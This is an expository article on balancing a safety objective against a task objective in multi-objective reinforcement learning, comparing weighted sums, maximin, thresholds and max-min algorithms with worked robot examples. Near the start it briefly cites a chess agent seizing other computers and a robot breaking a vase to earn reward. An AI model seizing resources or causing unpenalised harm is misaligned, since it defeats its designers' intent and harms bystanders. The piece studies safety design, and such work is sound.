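# Balancing a safety objective against a task objective on a single scale in reinforcement learning

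## The two objectives and the rules for combining them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Suppose a company trains a robot to sweep an office at night and rewards it for every square metre of clean floor, minus a small penalty for every second that passes. A vase stands on the shortest route. Going around the vase takes a few extra seconds, and the reward includes no penalty for breaking it, so the robot will break the vase more reliably as it gets better at earning reward.

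In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) trace this kind of accident to the same free search for reward that makes the method attractive. An agent that searches this way finds solutions its designers did not know, and some of those do harm that the reward does not account for. They cite an extreme example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which an agent whose only goal is to win chess games might take over other computers to play slightly better.

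A list of everything an agent should avoid harming, such as a vase, cables, a cat or a night guard's foot, has no natural end. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that the designer has to specify how the agent should behave in its environment in general, as well as what matters for the task, and that this is hard to do fully. A *low-impact agent* is meant to work without such a list. It has one score for its task and a second that penalises disturbance in general, on the theory (which Vamplew and colleagues take from earlier work on AI safety) that disruptions are mostly bad unless the task requires them, whatever the task is. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, call these the primary objective and the safety objective, and note that the safety objective usually has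 the higher priority despite the names. A plainer term for the primary objective is "task objective".

### One reward or a list of rewards

The standard model of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return of one run, or episode, is the sum of its discounted rewards, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The policy's value, $J(\pi) = E[G]$, is the average return over all the episodes the policy might produce.

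*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a *multi-objective* Markov decision process as an ordinary one except that each step returns a list of rewards, here one for the task and one for safety. The value of a policy is then also a list, $(J_{task}(\pi), J_{safety}(\pi))$, so policies can't always be ranked from best to worst. If one policy is at least as good as another on both objectives and better on at least one, it *Pareto-dominates* the other, and the designer can discard the dominated policy. When one policy does better on the task and the other does better on safety, someone has to decide how to trade off the objectives.

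A designer can replace the list of two rewards with a single number at each step if the combining rule is a weighted sum, because a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" implies that the list is never needed, since it holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. But a rule that takes the lower of the two scores can give a different result when applied at each step than when applied to the totals. Suppose an episode has two steps that pay (0, 3) and then (3, 0). The totals are 3 and 3, so the lower total is 3, but the lower reward at each step is 0, and those add up to 0. Roijers and colleagues use the same pair of rewards to show this for a related non-linear rule. Such rules cause problems for the usual learning algorithms, which calculate the value of a state from the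 next reward and the value of the next state and so assume that scores add up. When they don't, the best policy may have to depend on the rewards already collected, or choose actions partly at random.

### Three rules

The *weighted sum* multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds:

$$\max_\pi \; w_{task} J_{task}(\pi) + w_{safety} J_{safety}(\pi).$$

Each weight sets how much one unit of its objective adds to the total. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the objectives are kilos of two minerals from a mine, and the weights are the day's prices for those minerals.

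*Maximin* chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_i \; J_i(\pi).$$

The rule ignores whichever objective a policy scores higher on. That can be either safety or the task, depending on the policy, so the rule doesn't inherently favor safety.

In *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, the designer sets a threshold $T$ on the safety objective and compares policies first on $\min(J_{safety}(\pi), T)$, so safety beyond $T$ gives a policy no advantage. Among the policies that tie, the designer chooses the one with the highest $J_{task}$. If no policy reaches $T$, the designer chooses a policy with the highest $J_{safety}$.

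Invented scores for three routes the sweeping robot might take show how far the rules can part.

| Route | Task value | Safety value | Which rule chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | 2 | Weighted sum with equal weights |
| Around the furniture | 5 | 5 | Maximin |
| Along the walls only | 3 | 7 | Thresholded ordering with $T = 6$ |

If $T$ is lowered to 4, the thresholded rule also chooses the route around the furniture. A weighted sum never does, because with any positive weights one of the two lopsided routes scores higher than this route, which scores 5 on both objectives. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner in the same position, who prefers a site with some of both minerals although no pair of prices would make it the most valuable. This preference may be sensible even though no weighted sum can express it.

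Other rules fall between these three. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) observe in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* that putting a threshold on every objective, not just on safety, approximates maximin. Their own *soft maximin* rules give most weight to the worse-performing objective and some to the other.

### Averaging first or combining first

Maximin as written above uses the *average criterion*, $\min_i E[G_i]$, which averages each objective's score over many episodes and then takes the lower mean. The *per-episode criterion*, $E[\min_i G_i]$, takes the lower score within each episode and then averages those scores. Switching between these criteria can reverse the ranking of two policies under maximin, although the order of averaging and combining makes no difference for a weighted sum.

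If the robot goes straight across on one night in three and keeps to the walls on the other two, and each route always earns the scores in the table, it averages 5.33 on the task and 5.33 on safety. Both averages are higher than the 5 and 5 for the route around the furniture. But every night, one of the robot's two scores is only 2 or 3, so the mixture is worth 2.67 by the per-episode criterion, compared with 5 for the route around the furniture.

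Roijers and colleagues get the same reversal with a rule that multiplies the objectives. A gamble between (3, 0) and (0, 3) at even odds averages (1.5, 1.5), and the product of those averages is 2.25, which is higher than the product of 1 from a certain (1, 1). But the gamble's product is 0 in every episode, so the certain (1, 1) ranks higher when the rule is applied to each episode.

The right criterion depends on whether those affected experience many outcomes or only one. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) contrast a company that processes large numbers of video-editing jobs a day, and can reasonably focus on average power use and delay, with a patient who will go through a treatment once. A drug policy that alternates between strong relief with strong side effects and neither of the two may look excellent on average across a hospital but suit no individual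 patient. Damage often resembles the patient's case, because extra care one day does not repair a vase broken the day before. Sometimes even an episode is too long a unit. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits things, where injury rises steeply with the force of each impact and a series of light bumps never adds up to the harm of one crash. In that case, the non-linear rule should be applied at each step. They also argue that one problem can require several of these timescales at once, as exposure to a toxic substance does, and that existing methods each handle only one.

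### From the worst-off person to the worst objective

Maximin came to this field from political philosophy. John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), requires a society to choose, among the feasible economic systems compatible with equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, the one that leaves its least advantaged class best off. Smith and colleagues extend the idea to machines by noting that the lowest member of the set can be either the least-well-off person in a group or the objective with the lowest value, for instance when an agent balances a safety objective against a primary one.

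The maximin rule can be applied to objectives instead of people, but it is less clear that the reasons for it still hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls's main argument appeals to reciprocity. Under the difference principle, the better-off never gain at the expense of the worse-off, which free and equal citizens could accept without loss of self-respect. A safety score has no self-respect, so this argument does not obviously apply to it. Maximin is also the name of a rule for choosing under uncertainty by looking only at the worst possible outcome. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that this rule and the criterion of fairness are "two very different things". Smith and colleagues' case for balancing objectives draws on both. They appeal to fairness where each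 objective stands for a person's preferences, and to caution where each stands for a moral value, because they want to avoid a very bad result on any of those values.

Rawls's principle also relies on a common measure, which a robot's pair of objectives does not come with. He compared people by their shares of what he called primary goods, chiefly income and wealth, so a society can rank its classes by income before anyone applies the principle.

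### Levels, units and zero points

Scores can be comparable in some respects but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison between people's welfare, all of which also apply to objectives.

A *level comparison* puts one objective higher or lower than another. A school report makes one when it shows that a pupil is weaker in French than in mathematics, but it doesn't show how much an hour's practice would improve either. A *unit comparison* sets a gain on one objective against a loss on another. A commuter who pays four euros extra to save twenty minutes makes one without having to ask whether she is better off in time than in money, and it is hard to see what that question would mean. The *zero point* is the value that counts as neutral. Everyone agrees that on a bank statement it lies between credit and debt, but on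 a thermometer it depends on whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Maximin needs only level comparisons. The test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to ask which transformations of the scores leave the ranking unchanged. For maximin, any order-preserving transformation does, provided it is the same for everyone's scores. A plain sum needs unit comparisons. Adding a different constant to each person's scores doesn't change the ranking by sums, but it may change the ranking by maximin. In a weighted sum, the weights convert between units, so a designer who knows that a broken vase is exactly as bad as forty lost seconds has all she needs to use one. To use maximin, she would instead need to know whether the robot is currently doing worse at safety or at sweeping.

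This is a problem for one common reason for using maximin. Smith and colleagues want conservative rules partly because "no precise equivalence or conversion rate" can be determined between one moral value and another. That is a reason to distrust unit comparisons, but it does not provide the level comparisons that maximin requires.

Thresholded ordering needs only a point on the safety scale where "safe enough" begins, and that point does not depend on the task scale. If the objectives cannot be compared at all, few rules remain. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, if a rule works for every possible set of individual rankings, respects unanimity, and ranks each pair of options using only how individuals rank that pair, then one individual's preferences must always prevail. Amartya Sen showed that this still holds when each person's preferences are measured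 on a scale with meaningful units, as long as the scales cannot be compared between people. Applied to objectives, this leaves rules such as giving safety absolute priority and using the task only to break ties.

The choice of zero point affects what a robot has an incentive to do. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits a penalty for side effects into a baseline state and a measure of deviation from it. The baseline is the state that counts as zero harm, and a badly chosen one gives the agent odd incentives, for instance to prevent irreversible changes that other agents are making. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) assigns the value 0 to taking no action. In many low-impact designs, though, the safety score can only be zero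 or negative, while the task score is typically positive. If maximin is applied to these scores without rescaling, the lower score is nearly always the safety score, so the task score has almost no effect. A robot that spends the night on its charger scores 0 on both objectives, and no other behaviour can score higher.

Around the furniture, the robot scored 5 on the task and 5 on safety, and maximin treated the two scores as equal. But the task score might count tens of square metres, while the safety score might be someone's estimate of how much a vase matters. In their essay, Smith and colleagues call the problem of making such scores comparable the "objective calibration problem". They hold that setting some relative scale is unavoidable, and list as an open question whether an agent could learn one. Their 2021 workshop paper gives each objective its own scaling factor, which a person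 could specify or an algorithm could work out. In the experiments, they set every factor to 1 and varied the rewards themselves.

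## A delivery robot worked by hand: how the scale decides the policy

A hypothetical delivery robot drives along pavements for an hour at a time. Its task value is the average number of parcels it delivers in an hour. Its safety value is the average gap it leaves between itself and pedestrians, in tenths of a metre, minus a deduction for anyone it hits. The designer can choose from three policies, and the robot hits no one under any of them.

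| Policy | Task value | Safety value | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Careful | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Timid | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Maximin selects the careful policy, whose lower value is its task value of 5. Five parcels an hour therefore counts as a worse result than a gap of sixty centimetres because of the units used, although the designer never made that judgement.

### A policy that no weighted sum chooses

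Put a weight $w$ on the task and $1-w$ on safety. The three totals are

$$\text{fast: } 3 + 6w, \qquad \text{careful: } 6 - w, \qquad \text{timid: } 10 - 9w.$$

The careful policy beats the fast one only if $w$ is below 3/7 and the timid one only if $w$ is above 1/2, so no weight lets it beat both. Mixing the other two policies shows why. A robot that runs the fast policy for half its hours and the timid policy for the other half averages (5, 6.5), which is as many parcels as the careful policy delivers and a wider gap. Its weighted total is therefore higher than the careful policy's for any positive weights. That total is the average of the fast and timid totals, so at least one of those two must be as high as the mixture's, and therefore higher than the careful policy's.

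This is a fault in weighted sums only if the designer would reject the mixture. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that when policies may act at random, weighted sums can find every policy that no other beats on all objectives at once, but that they may miss some when policies must be deterministic. One reason to want the careful policy anyway is that a pedestrian who meets the robot in one of its fast hours gets no benefit from the timid ones.

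Trained agents miss such policies too. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a standard test problem called Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine weighs the value of a treasure against the number of moves to reach it. The more valuable of the ten treasures lie farther away. No route to one treasure dominates the route to another, but in the version they used, the routes to the middling treasures lie below the line joining the two extremes, as the careful policy does. They trained an agent with eleven weightings, for 400,000 steps each, and averaged the results over ten trials. The agents trained on weighted sums found two of the ten routes, to the nearest treasure and the farthest. Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a set of undominated policies instead of combining the scores, found nine. More closely spaced weights would not have closed the gap,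 for the same reason that no $w$ works for the robot.

A designer could easily overlook the loss. Researchers often grade a set of policies by its hypervolume, which is the size of the region of scores that the set covers. The two extreme routes alone score 777.66, only about 3% less than the 801.84 for the full set of ten.

Shah and Jeewa also tried Chebyshev scalarisation, a close relative of maximin. It starts from an ideal point slightly better than the best value seen on each objective, and chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. If we take the robot's ideal point to be simply (9, 10) and weight both objectives equally, the largest shortfalls are 7 for the fast policy, 4 for the careful one and 8 for the timid one, so the rule chooses the careful policy. In Deep Sea Treasure, though, the method ended with only three routes. Under both rules, the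 agent found some good routes during training and then lost them, so a rule that can select a policy in principle may still not produce an agent that follows it.

In the paper's second test, a grid of four rooms with three kinds of object to collect, the weighted sums did better than the Chebyshev rule. The paper's text gives 14 policies for the weighted sums and 11 for the Chebyshev rule, while its table of results gives 12 and 9. Nobody knows the full set of best policies for that grid, but the result is a reason not to assume that weighted sums miss the good compromises in every problem.

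### Changing the unit of safety

Suppose the designer, worried about pedestrians, triples every safety score to give safety more weight. The policies now score (9, 9), (5, 18) and (1, 30), and maximin selects the fast one. Suppose instead that a colleague records the gap in metres, which multiplies every safety score by 0.1. The policies then score (9, 0.3), (5, 0.6) and (1, 1), and maximin selects the timid one. In both cases, the robot's driving under each policy is unchanged.

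Rescaling the safety scores shifts a weighted sum's choice in the opposite direction. With equal weights and the original scores, the totals are 12, 11 and 11, so the fast policy wins. Tripling the safety scores gives 18, 23 and 31, and the timid policy wins. Recording the gap in metres gives 9.3, 5.6 and 2, and the fast policy wins by more than with the original scores.

Tripling the safety scores in a weighted sum makes each centimetre of gap worth three times as many parcels. Under maximin, scaling up positive safety scores instead reduces the influence of safety on the choice, because the rule considers only each policy's lower score. Once the fast policy's thirty centimetres count as 9, its safety score equals its delivery score, and the other two policies score lower on deliveries than on safety.

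The direction of the effect depends on safety being scored upwards from a floor. The Chebyshev rule scores it downwards from an ideal, so the designer's tripling has the effect she wanted. The policies' largest shortfalls become 21, 12 and 8, and the timid policy wins because its largest shortfall is the smallest. A designer who wants to give safety more influence therefore needs to know whether it is scored up from a floor or down from an ideal.

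The scale doesn't have to be exact. If $k$ is the number that multiplies the safety scores, maximin chooses the timid policy when $k$ is below 1/6, the careful policy when it is between 1/6 and 5/3, and the fast policy above that. The upper limit is ten times the lower one, so a designer with a rough idea of the right factor might well get the careful policy. That range depends on these three policies, however, and adding a fourth between two of them could make it much narrower.

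### Moving the zero point

Now suppose the designer writes safety as a penalty, with zero harm assigned to the full metre that the timid policy leaves. This subtracts 10 from every safety score, so the policies become (9, −7), (5, −4) and (1, 0). Maximin now chooses the timid policy. The weighted sum still ranks the policies in the same order, because the subtraction lowers every total by the same amount.

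Smaller shifts do less. The careful policy remains maximin's choice if the designer adds anything up to 2 to the safety scores or subtracts anything up to 5. But the usual penalty goes all the way, and then the outcome doesn't depend on the particular policies. If

$$J_{safety}(\pi) \le 0 \le J_{task}(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

then the lower of the two values is always the safety value, and

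$$\max_\pi \min\big(J_{task}(\pi), J_{safety}(\pi)\big) = \max_\pi J_{safety}(\pi).$$

The task value no longer affects the ranking, so the fast policy would rank no higher even if it delivered nine hundred parcels an hour. To make the task count again, the designer has to move the zero point. Changing the unit can't do this, because a penalty multiplied by any positive number is still a penalty.

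This happens most often at zero, but it can happen elsewhere. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that whenever one objective's value is never higher than any of the others', maximin is the same as maximising that objective alone. It also proves that this is the only case in which a single reward at each step, dependent only on the current state and action, can reproduce maximin's ranking of all policies. Any ranking that such a reward can reproduce is also the ranking of some weighted sum of the objectives, and maximin's ranking meets that condition only when it is the same as one objective's ranking. So if an engineer finds that an ordinary single reward matches her maximin rule perfectly, the zero point is probably wrong.

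Skalse and Abate's proof concerns the whole ranking of policies, including the order of suboptimal ones. A single reward can always make a particular deterministic policy rank first, but the designer would have to know which policy she wanted before writing the reward. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the others correctly too.

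### What each rule has to know

Welfare economists worked out the pattern behind these results in the 1970s, for people instead of objectives. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) describes their method, which treats a condition on social judgements as a limit on the information those judgements may use. The theory extends fairly easily to robots. A later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), remarks that the theory can be read as a branch of multi-objective decision theory.

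Maximin's ranking, as the previous section noted, survives any increasing function $\varphi$ applied to both objectives' values alike. Such a function keeps the lower of two numbers lower, so

$$\min(\varphi(a), \varphi(b)) = \varphi(\min(a, b)),$$

and since $\varphi$ also keeps the policies' lower values in order, the ranking can't change. Squaring every value is an example, as long as all are positive. The robot's policies become (81, 9), (25, 36) and (1, 100). The lower values are 9, 25 and 1, and the careful policy still wins. The plain sums become 90, 61 and 101, so the equal-weight choice switches from the fast policy to the timid one.

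Maximin uses only the order of the six numbers in the robot's table. From worst to best, they are the timid policy's deliveries, the fast policy's gap, the careful policy's deliveries, the careful policy's gap, the fast policy's deliveries and the timid policy's gap. To defend the choice, the designer has to claim, for example, that five parcels an hour is worse as a delivery rate than sixty centimetres is as a safety gap. A weighted sum relies on a different kind of claim, such as that four more parcels an hour would make up for thirty centimetres less room. The first is a level comparison and the second a unit comparison, as described in the previous section, and neither can replace the other.

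Maximin has a refinement called *leximin*, which compares the lowest scores first and, if those tie, the next lowest. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), d'Aspremont and Gevers start from three conditions that leximin and the plain sum both meet: the ranking of two options depends only on their scores; an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher; and it makes no difference which person has which score. Maximin fails the second condition because it ignores any gain that leaves the lowest score unchanged. The plain sum is the only rule that meets all three conditions if the ranking must also stay the same when each person's zero point is changed separately, with one unit shared by all. If the ranking must instead stay the same whenever the same increasing function is applied to everyone's scores, the three conditions lead to leximin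 once two more are added: people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking, and the rule doesn't always favour the best-off.

Leximin partly solves the problem for the robot with a penalty score, because the task can decide between two policies that are equally safe. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that leximin follows from weak assumptions. Suppose a rule based on comparisons of levels agrees with leximin whenever only two people have a stake in the choice. The rule then agrees with leximin for any number of people, provided that people's scores can take any pattern and that options outside the choice don't affect it.

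The designer has even less room with only two objectives. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, set out a theorem for rules that use only level comparisons, treat everyone alike, rank a gain for all as an improvement and don't jump when scores change slightly. Every such rule ranks options by the score at one fixed position, such as the lowest or the third lowest. Two objectives give only two positions, so the choice is between maximin and its opposite, which ranks options only by the higher score. Few designers would want the opposite. They are more likely to dispute the condition that everyone be treated alike, since someone who thinks safety matters more than parcels has no reason to accept that (9, 3) is exactly as good as (3, 9).

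These theorems can make maximin seem less demanding because it needs no exchange rate between parcels and centimetres, but D'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that this advantage was real. They thought that if an observer can compare people at all, it is natural to assume she can compare both their levels and their gains. The doubt seems stronger for objectives. Arrow suggested that level comparisons between people could come from "extended sympathy", which means judging whether it is better to be oneself in one situation or someone else in another. This method doesn't work for objectives, because a delivery rate has no experience to imagine. A designer who knows how bad five parcels an hour is compared with a gap of sixty centimetres probably knows it from thinking about customers and pedestrians, and that would also tell her something about exchange rates.

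### Curving the scores before averaging them

Maximin chooses the same policy if an increasing function is applied to all the values it compares. In reinforcement learning, those values are averages over many episodes. An engineer is more likely to apply the function earlier, to the score of each episode or step. Maximin may then choose a different policy, because averaging the transformed scores is not generally the same as transforming the average. For example, the average of the squares is usually not the square of the average.

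Suppose the fast policy's average gap of 3 comes from leaving 1.2 metres in one hour out of four and no gap in the other three. Suppose also that its delivery score and both of the careful policy's scores are the same every hour. Squaring the averages gives the fast policy (81, 9), as before. Squaring each hour's score before averaging gives it a safety value of 144/4 = 36. Its lower value is then 36, compared with 25 for the careful policy, so maximin chooses the fast policy, even though the engineer applied the same increasing function to both objectives.

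Squaring favors uneven results because a very good hour gains more than several bad hours lose. A function that flattens out at higher scores, such as a square root, penalizes uneven results, and economists usually model risk aversion this way. Both functions change the designer's attitude to risk as well as the scale. Only straight lines, $a + b\,G$ with $b$ positive, have the same effect whether they are applied before or after averaging. Applying a function to episode scores can therefore change the policy maximin picks in many cases where applying it to the final values would not.

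Even a straight-line function can cause trouble when applied to each step's reward, because a constant added at every step adds more to a long episode's total than to a short one's. The designer also generally can't get the effect of a curved function by rewriting the reward for each step, since, as Skalse and Abate show, no single reward of the usual kind reproduces a curved increasing function of an episode's total.

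### Putting both scores on a range from 0 to 1

If the units and zero points of the two scores are arbitrary, we would like a rule that doesn't depend on them. The results of Arrow and Sen in the previous section show that no such rule can treat the objectives alike, prefer a gain on all of them, and use only the scores of the options being compared, so any fix has to draw on something besides those scores.

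Range normalisation brings in the other options. It gives the worst available value on each objective the score 0 and the best the score 1:

$$\tilde{J}_i(\pi) = \frac{J_i(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} J_i(\pi')}{\max_{\pi'} J_i(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J_i(\pi')}.$$

A constant added to the original scores cancels in the subtractions, and a change of unit cancels in the division. The fast policy now scores (1, 0), the careful policy (0.5, 0.43) and the timid policy (0, 1). Maximin chooses the careful policy whether the designer triples the safety scores, records them in metres or writes them as penalties.

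The designer's software now lists a fourth policy, in which the robot drives straight through crowds. It delivers nine parcels an hour, no more than the fast policy, and its safety value is −11. Nobody would choose it, and under plain maximin it has no effect on the other three. But it extends the range of safety scores, which now run from −11 to 10.

| Policy | Normalised task | Safety without the fourth policy | Safety with it |
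|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Timid | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Through the crowd | 1 | – | 0 |

The fast policy's lower score has risen from 0 to 0.67, while the careful policy's has risen only to 0.5, limited by its delivery score. Maximin now chooses the fast policy. Any fourth policy that delivers between one and nine parcels an hour and has a safety value below −4 would have had the same effect. The lower the fourth policy's safety value, the closer together the other policies' safety scores become, until the choice among them depends almost entirely on deliveries.

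Arrow raised a similar objection to adding up normalised scores: adding an option that everyone considers the worst can change the order of the best options. D'Aspremont and Gevers reply that the objection is weaker if the list already includes the worst imaginable outcome, because no new option can then lower the bottom of the scale. This would make the robot's choice stable, but safety would barely affect it. If the worst imaginable outcome has a safety value of −1,000, the three ordinary policies score 0.993, 0.996 and 1 on safety, and maximin always chooses the fast one.

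The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky avoided this trap in their 1975 solution for how two parties should divide the gains from a bargain. Like range normalisation, their solution compares each side's gain with the most that side could gain, but it measures gains from the outcome if talks fail instead of from the worst available option. A robot's designer could do the same if she had an equivalent of the outcome without a deal.

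### Multiplying the gains

The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution uses that same fallback, usually called the status quo, and multiplies the gains over it:

$$\max_\pi \; \big(J_{task}(\pi) - d_{task}\big)\big(J_{safety}(\pi) - d_{safety}\big),$$

where $d$ is the pair of status quo values. With both set at zero, the robot's products are 27, 30 and 10, and the careful policy wins. Tripling the safety scores triples all three products, and recording the gap in metres divides them all by ten, so neither affects the choice. The drive through the crowd doesn't affect it either, because no other policy's product depends on it.

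Moving the zero point of the safety scale, however, can change which policy wins. Suppose the robot measures the gap from a sensor ten centimetres behind its bumper, which adds 1 to every safety score. The products become 36, 35 and 11, and the fast policy wins. Plain maximin would still choose the careful policy. The Nash product is unaffected by a shift only if the designer shifts $d_{safety}$ along with the scores, so she has to know which situation $d_{safety}$ represents.

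The obvious status quo for a robot is to leave it parked. A parked robot delivers nothing but gives everyone at least a metre of room, so none of the three policies improves on it for safety. The Nash product suits two parties who both stand to gain from an agreement. As d'Aspremont and Gevers note, it does not apply to options that leave anyone no better off than the status quo, so it cannot compare these policies.

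The designer could instead compare the robot with the bicycle courier it replaces. If the courier delivers three parcels an hour and leaves pedestrians twenty centimetres of clearance, the careful policy scores 8 and the fast one 6, and the timid policy is excluded because it delivers less than the courier. If the courier delivers four parcels an hour, the fast policy scores 5 and the careful one 4.

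## Algorithms that maximise the worst objective exactly

Unlike the delivery robot's designer, who had three finished policies to choose from, a learning agent has no such list. It can also act partly at random, which gives it options beyond those three. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that searches all these policies for the one whose lowest average score is highest. If the robot runs its fast policy in 60% of its hours and its timid policy in the other 40%, it averages 5.8 parcels an hour and a gap of 5.8 tenths of a metre. The mixture's lower score is therefore 5.8, compared with 5 for the careful policy, so the mixture is better under the average criterion.

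### Why the right weights give the same value

The algorithm relies on an identity between maximin and weighted sums:

$$\max_\pi \min_k J_k(\pi) \;=\; \min_{w} \max_\pi \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi),$$

where the weights $w_k$ are never negative and add up to 1, and the policies may act at random. The left side is the best worst score that any policy achieves. On the right, someone chooses the weights so that the best achievable weighted sum is as small as possible.

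Half of the identity is easy to see. A weighted average of several numbers is never below the lowest of them, so a policy's lowest score is never above its weighted sum, which in turn is never above the best weighted sum. Every set of weights therefore puts a ceiling on what maximin can achieve. For the robot, equal weights give a ceiling of 6. With a weight $w$ on the task, the lowest ceiling is where the weighted totals of the fast and timid policies cross:

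$$3 + 6w = 10 - 9w, \qquad w = \tfrac{7}{15}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 5.8.$$

The careful policy's total there is only 5.53. Since the 60/40 mixture reaches 5.8 on both objectives, no policy can do better.

The other half of the identity is that some policy always reaches the lowest ceiling. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its task score on the horizontal axis and its safety score on the vertical axis. Because the robot can mix policies, every point on the line between two achievable points is also achievable, so the achievable region is convex. Let $v$ be the best worst score. No achievable point has both scores above $v$, so the region does not overlap the quadrant above and to the right of $(v, v)$. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap, and the slope of that line gives weights for which no policy's weighted total exceeds $v$. The argument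 fails if the robot isn't allowed to mix policies. The best worst score among the three policies alone is 5, while the lowest ceiling is still 5.8.

Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, point out that the standard minimax theorem does not deliver this result directly, because a policy's value is not a concave function of its action probabilities. Park and colleagues get around this by describing a policy through $d(s,a)$, the discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each objective's value is then a plain sum, and the problem becomes a linear program:

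$$\max_{d,\,c} \; c \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_k(s,a) \ge c \;\text{ for every objective } k,$$

together with balance equations that make the visits to each state match the ways of arriving there. The weights $w_k$ are the multipliers on the conditions that each objective reach at least $c$.

### Learning the weights

The right side of the identity suggests training an ordinary learner on a weighted reward, adjusting the weights to lower its total, and repeating. Park and colleagues prove that the best weighted sum is a convex function of the weights, so small steps that reduce it lead towards its minimum. For the robot, equal weights favour the fast policy. Its task score is 6 higher than its safety score, so moving weight from the task to safety lowers the total until $w = 7/15$, where the timid policy has the same total.

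But an ordinary learner given those weights may still return the wrong policy. The fast policy, the timid policy and every mixture of them have the same weighted score of 5.8, and a learner that settles on the fast or the timid policy alone gets a worst score of 3 or 1. Park and colleagues show the same problem with an agent that repeatedly chooses among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The correct weights are one half each, but always choosing either one of the two actions they favour leaves one objective at zero.

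Their remedy is a small bonus for randomness, $\alpha$ times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the weighted total it expects after that action. In the three-action example, the first two actions each get a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{-1/(2\alpha)}},$$

which is 49.8% for $\alpha = 0.1$ and approaches one half as $\alpha$ shrinks. If the robot chooses among its three policies once an hour with the same $\alpha$, it runs fast about 58% of the time, timid 38% and careful 3%. The bonus adds the same amount to both scores, so it never changes which of them is lower.

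In practice, the agent has no model of its environment, so it can't solve the linear program. Instead, it trains a neural network to estimate $Q$ from experience. To adjust the objectives' weights, it makes 20 copies of the network, trains each for one step with slightly different weights, and fits a linear function from the weights to the estimated totals. The slope gives the change in weights that lowers the total fastest.

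Park and colleagues compared this with two learners. One was trained on the average of the rewards, which is a weighted sum with equal weights, and the other was trained to maximise the per-episode minimum. The table gives the lowest average score in each test.

| Test | Maximin algorithm | Averaged reward | Per-episode minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Traffic lights | −1455 | −2397 | −1837 |
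| Species conservation | 27 | 4 | 22 |

In Four-Room, an agent in a maze collects one item of the first type and three of the second, which lie together near a different exit. This test is weak evidence about maximin, because an agent with enough time can collect everything. That policy is best on both objectives, and therefore under any positive weights, so the averaged learner's lower score reflects incomplete learning. The per-episode learner did worst because its estimate of the minimum stays at zero until it happens to collect both types.

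The objectives in the traffic test conflict. Every 30 seconds, a controller chooses which cars may move at a junction, and each of the four roads has its own score, proportional to the total time its cars spend waiting. Four times as many cars arrive from the north and south as from the east and west. The algorithm learned weights of 0.43 and 0.30 for the two busy roads and 0.15 and 0.12 for the quiet ones. The standard deviation across the four roads' scores was 175, compared with 937 for the averaged learner.

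### Giving the weights to an opponent

Byeon and colleagues treat the same problem as a game in which a learner picks a policy to raise the weighted sum and an adversary picks the weights to lower it. An unrestricted adversary would put all the weight on whichever objective is currently worst. An earlier method, GGF-PPO, works this way, and on the robot it would train for deliveries alone, then for safety alone, then for deliveries again. Only the average of all the policies produced during training converges, which is little help to an engineer who deploys the last one.

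Byeon and colleagues restrain the adversary with an entropy bonus of its own, of strength $\tau_w$. After each round the new weights follow

$$w_k^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; w_k^{\,\beta}\; e^{-(1-\beta) J_k / \tau_w},$$

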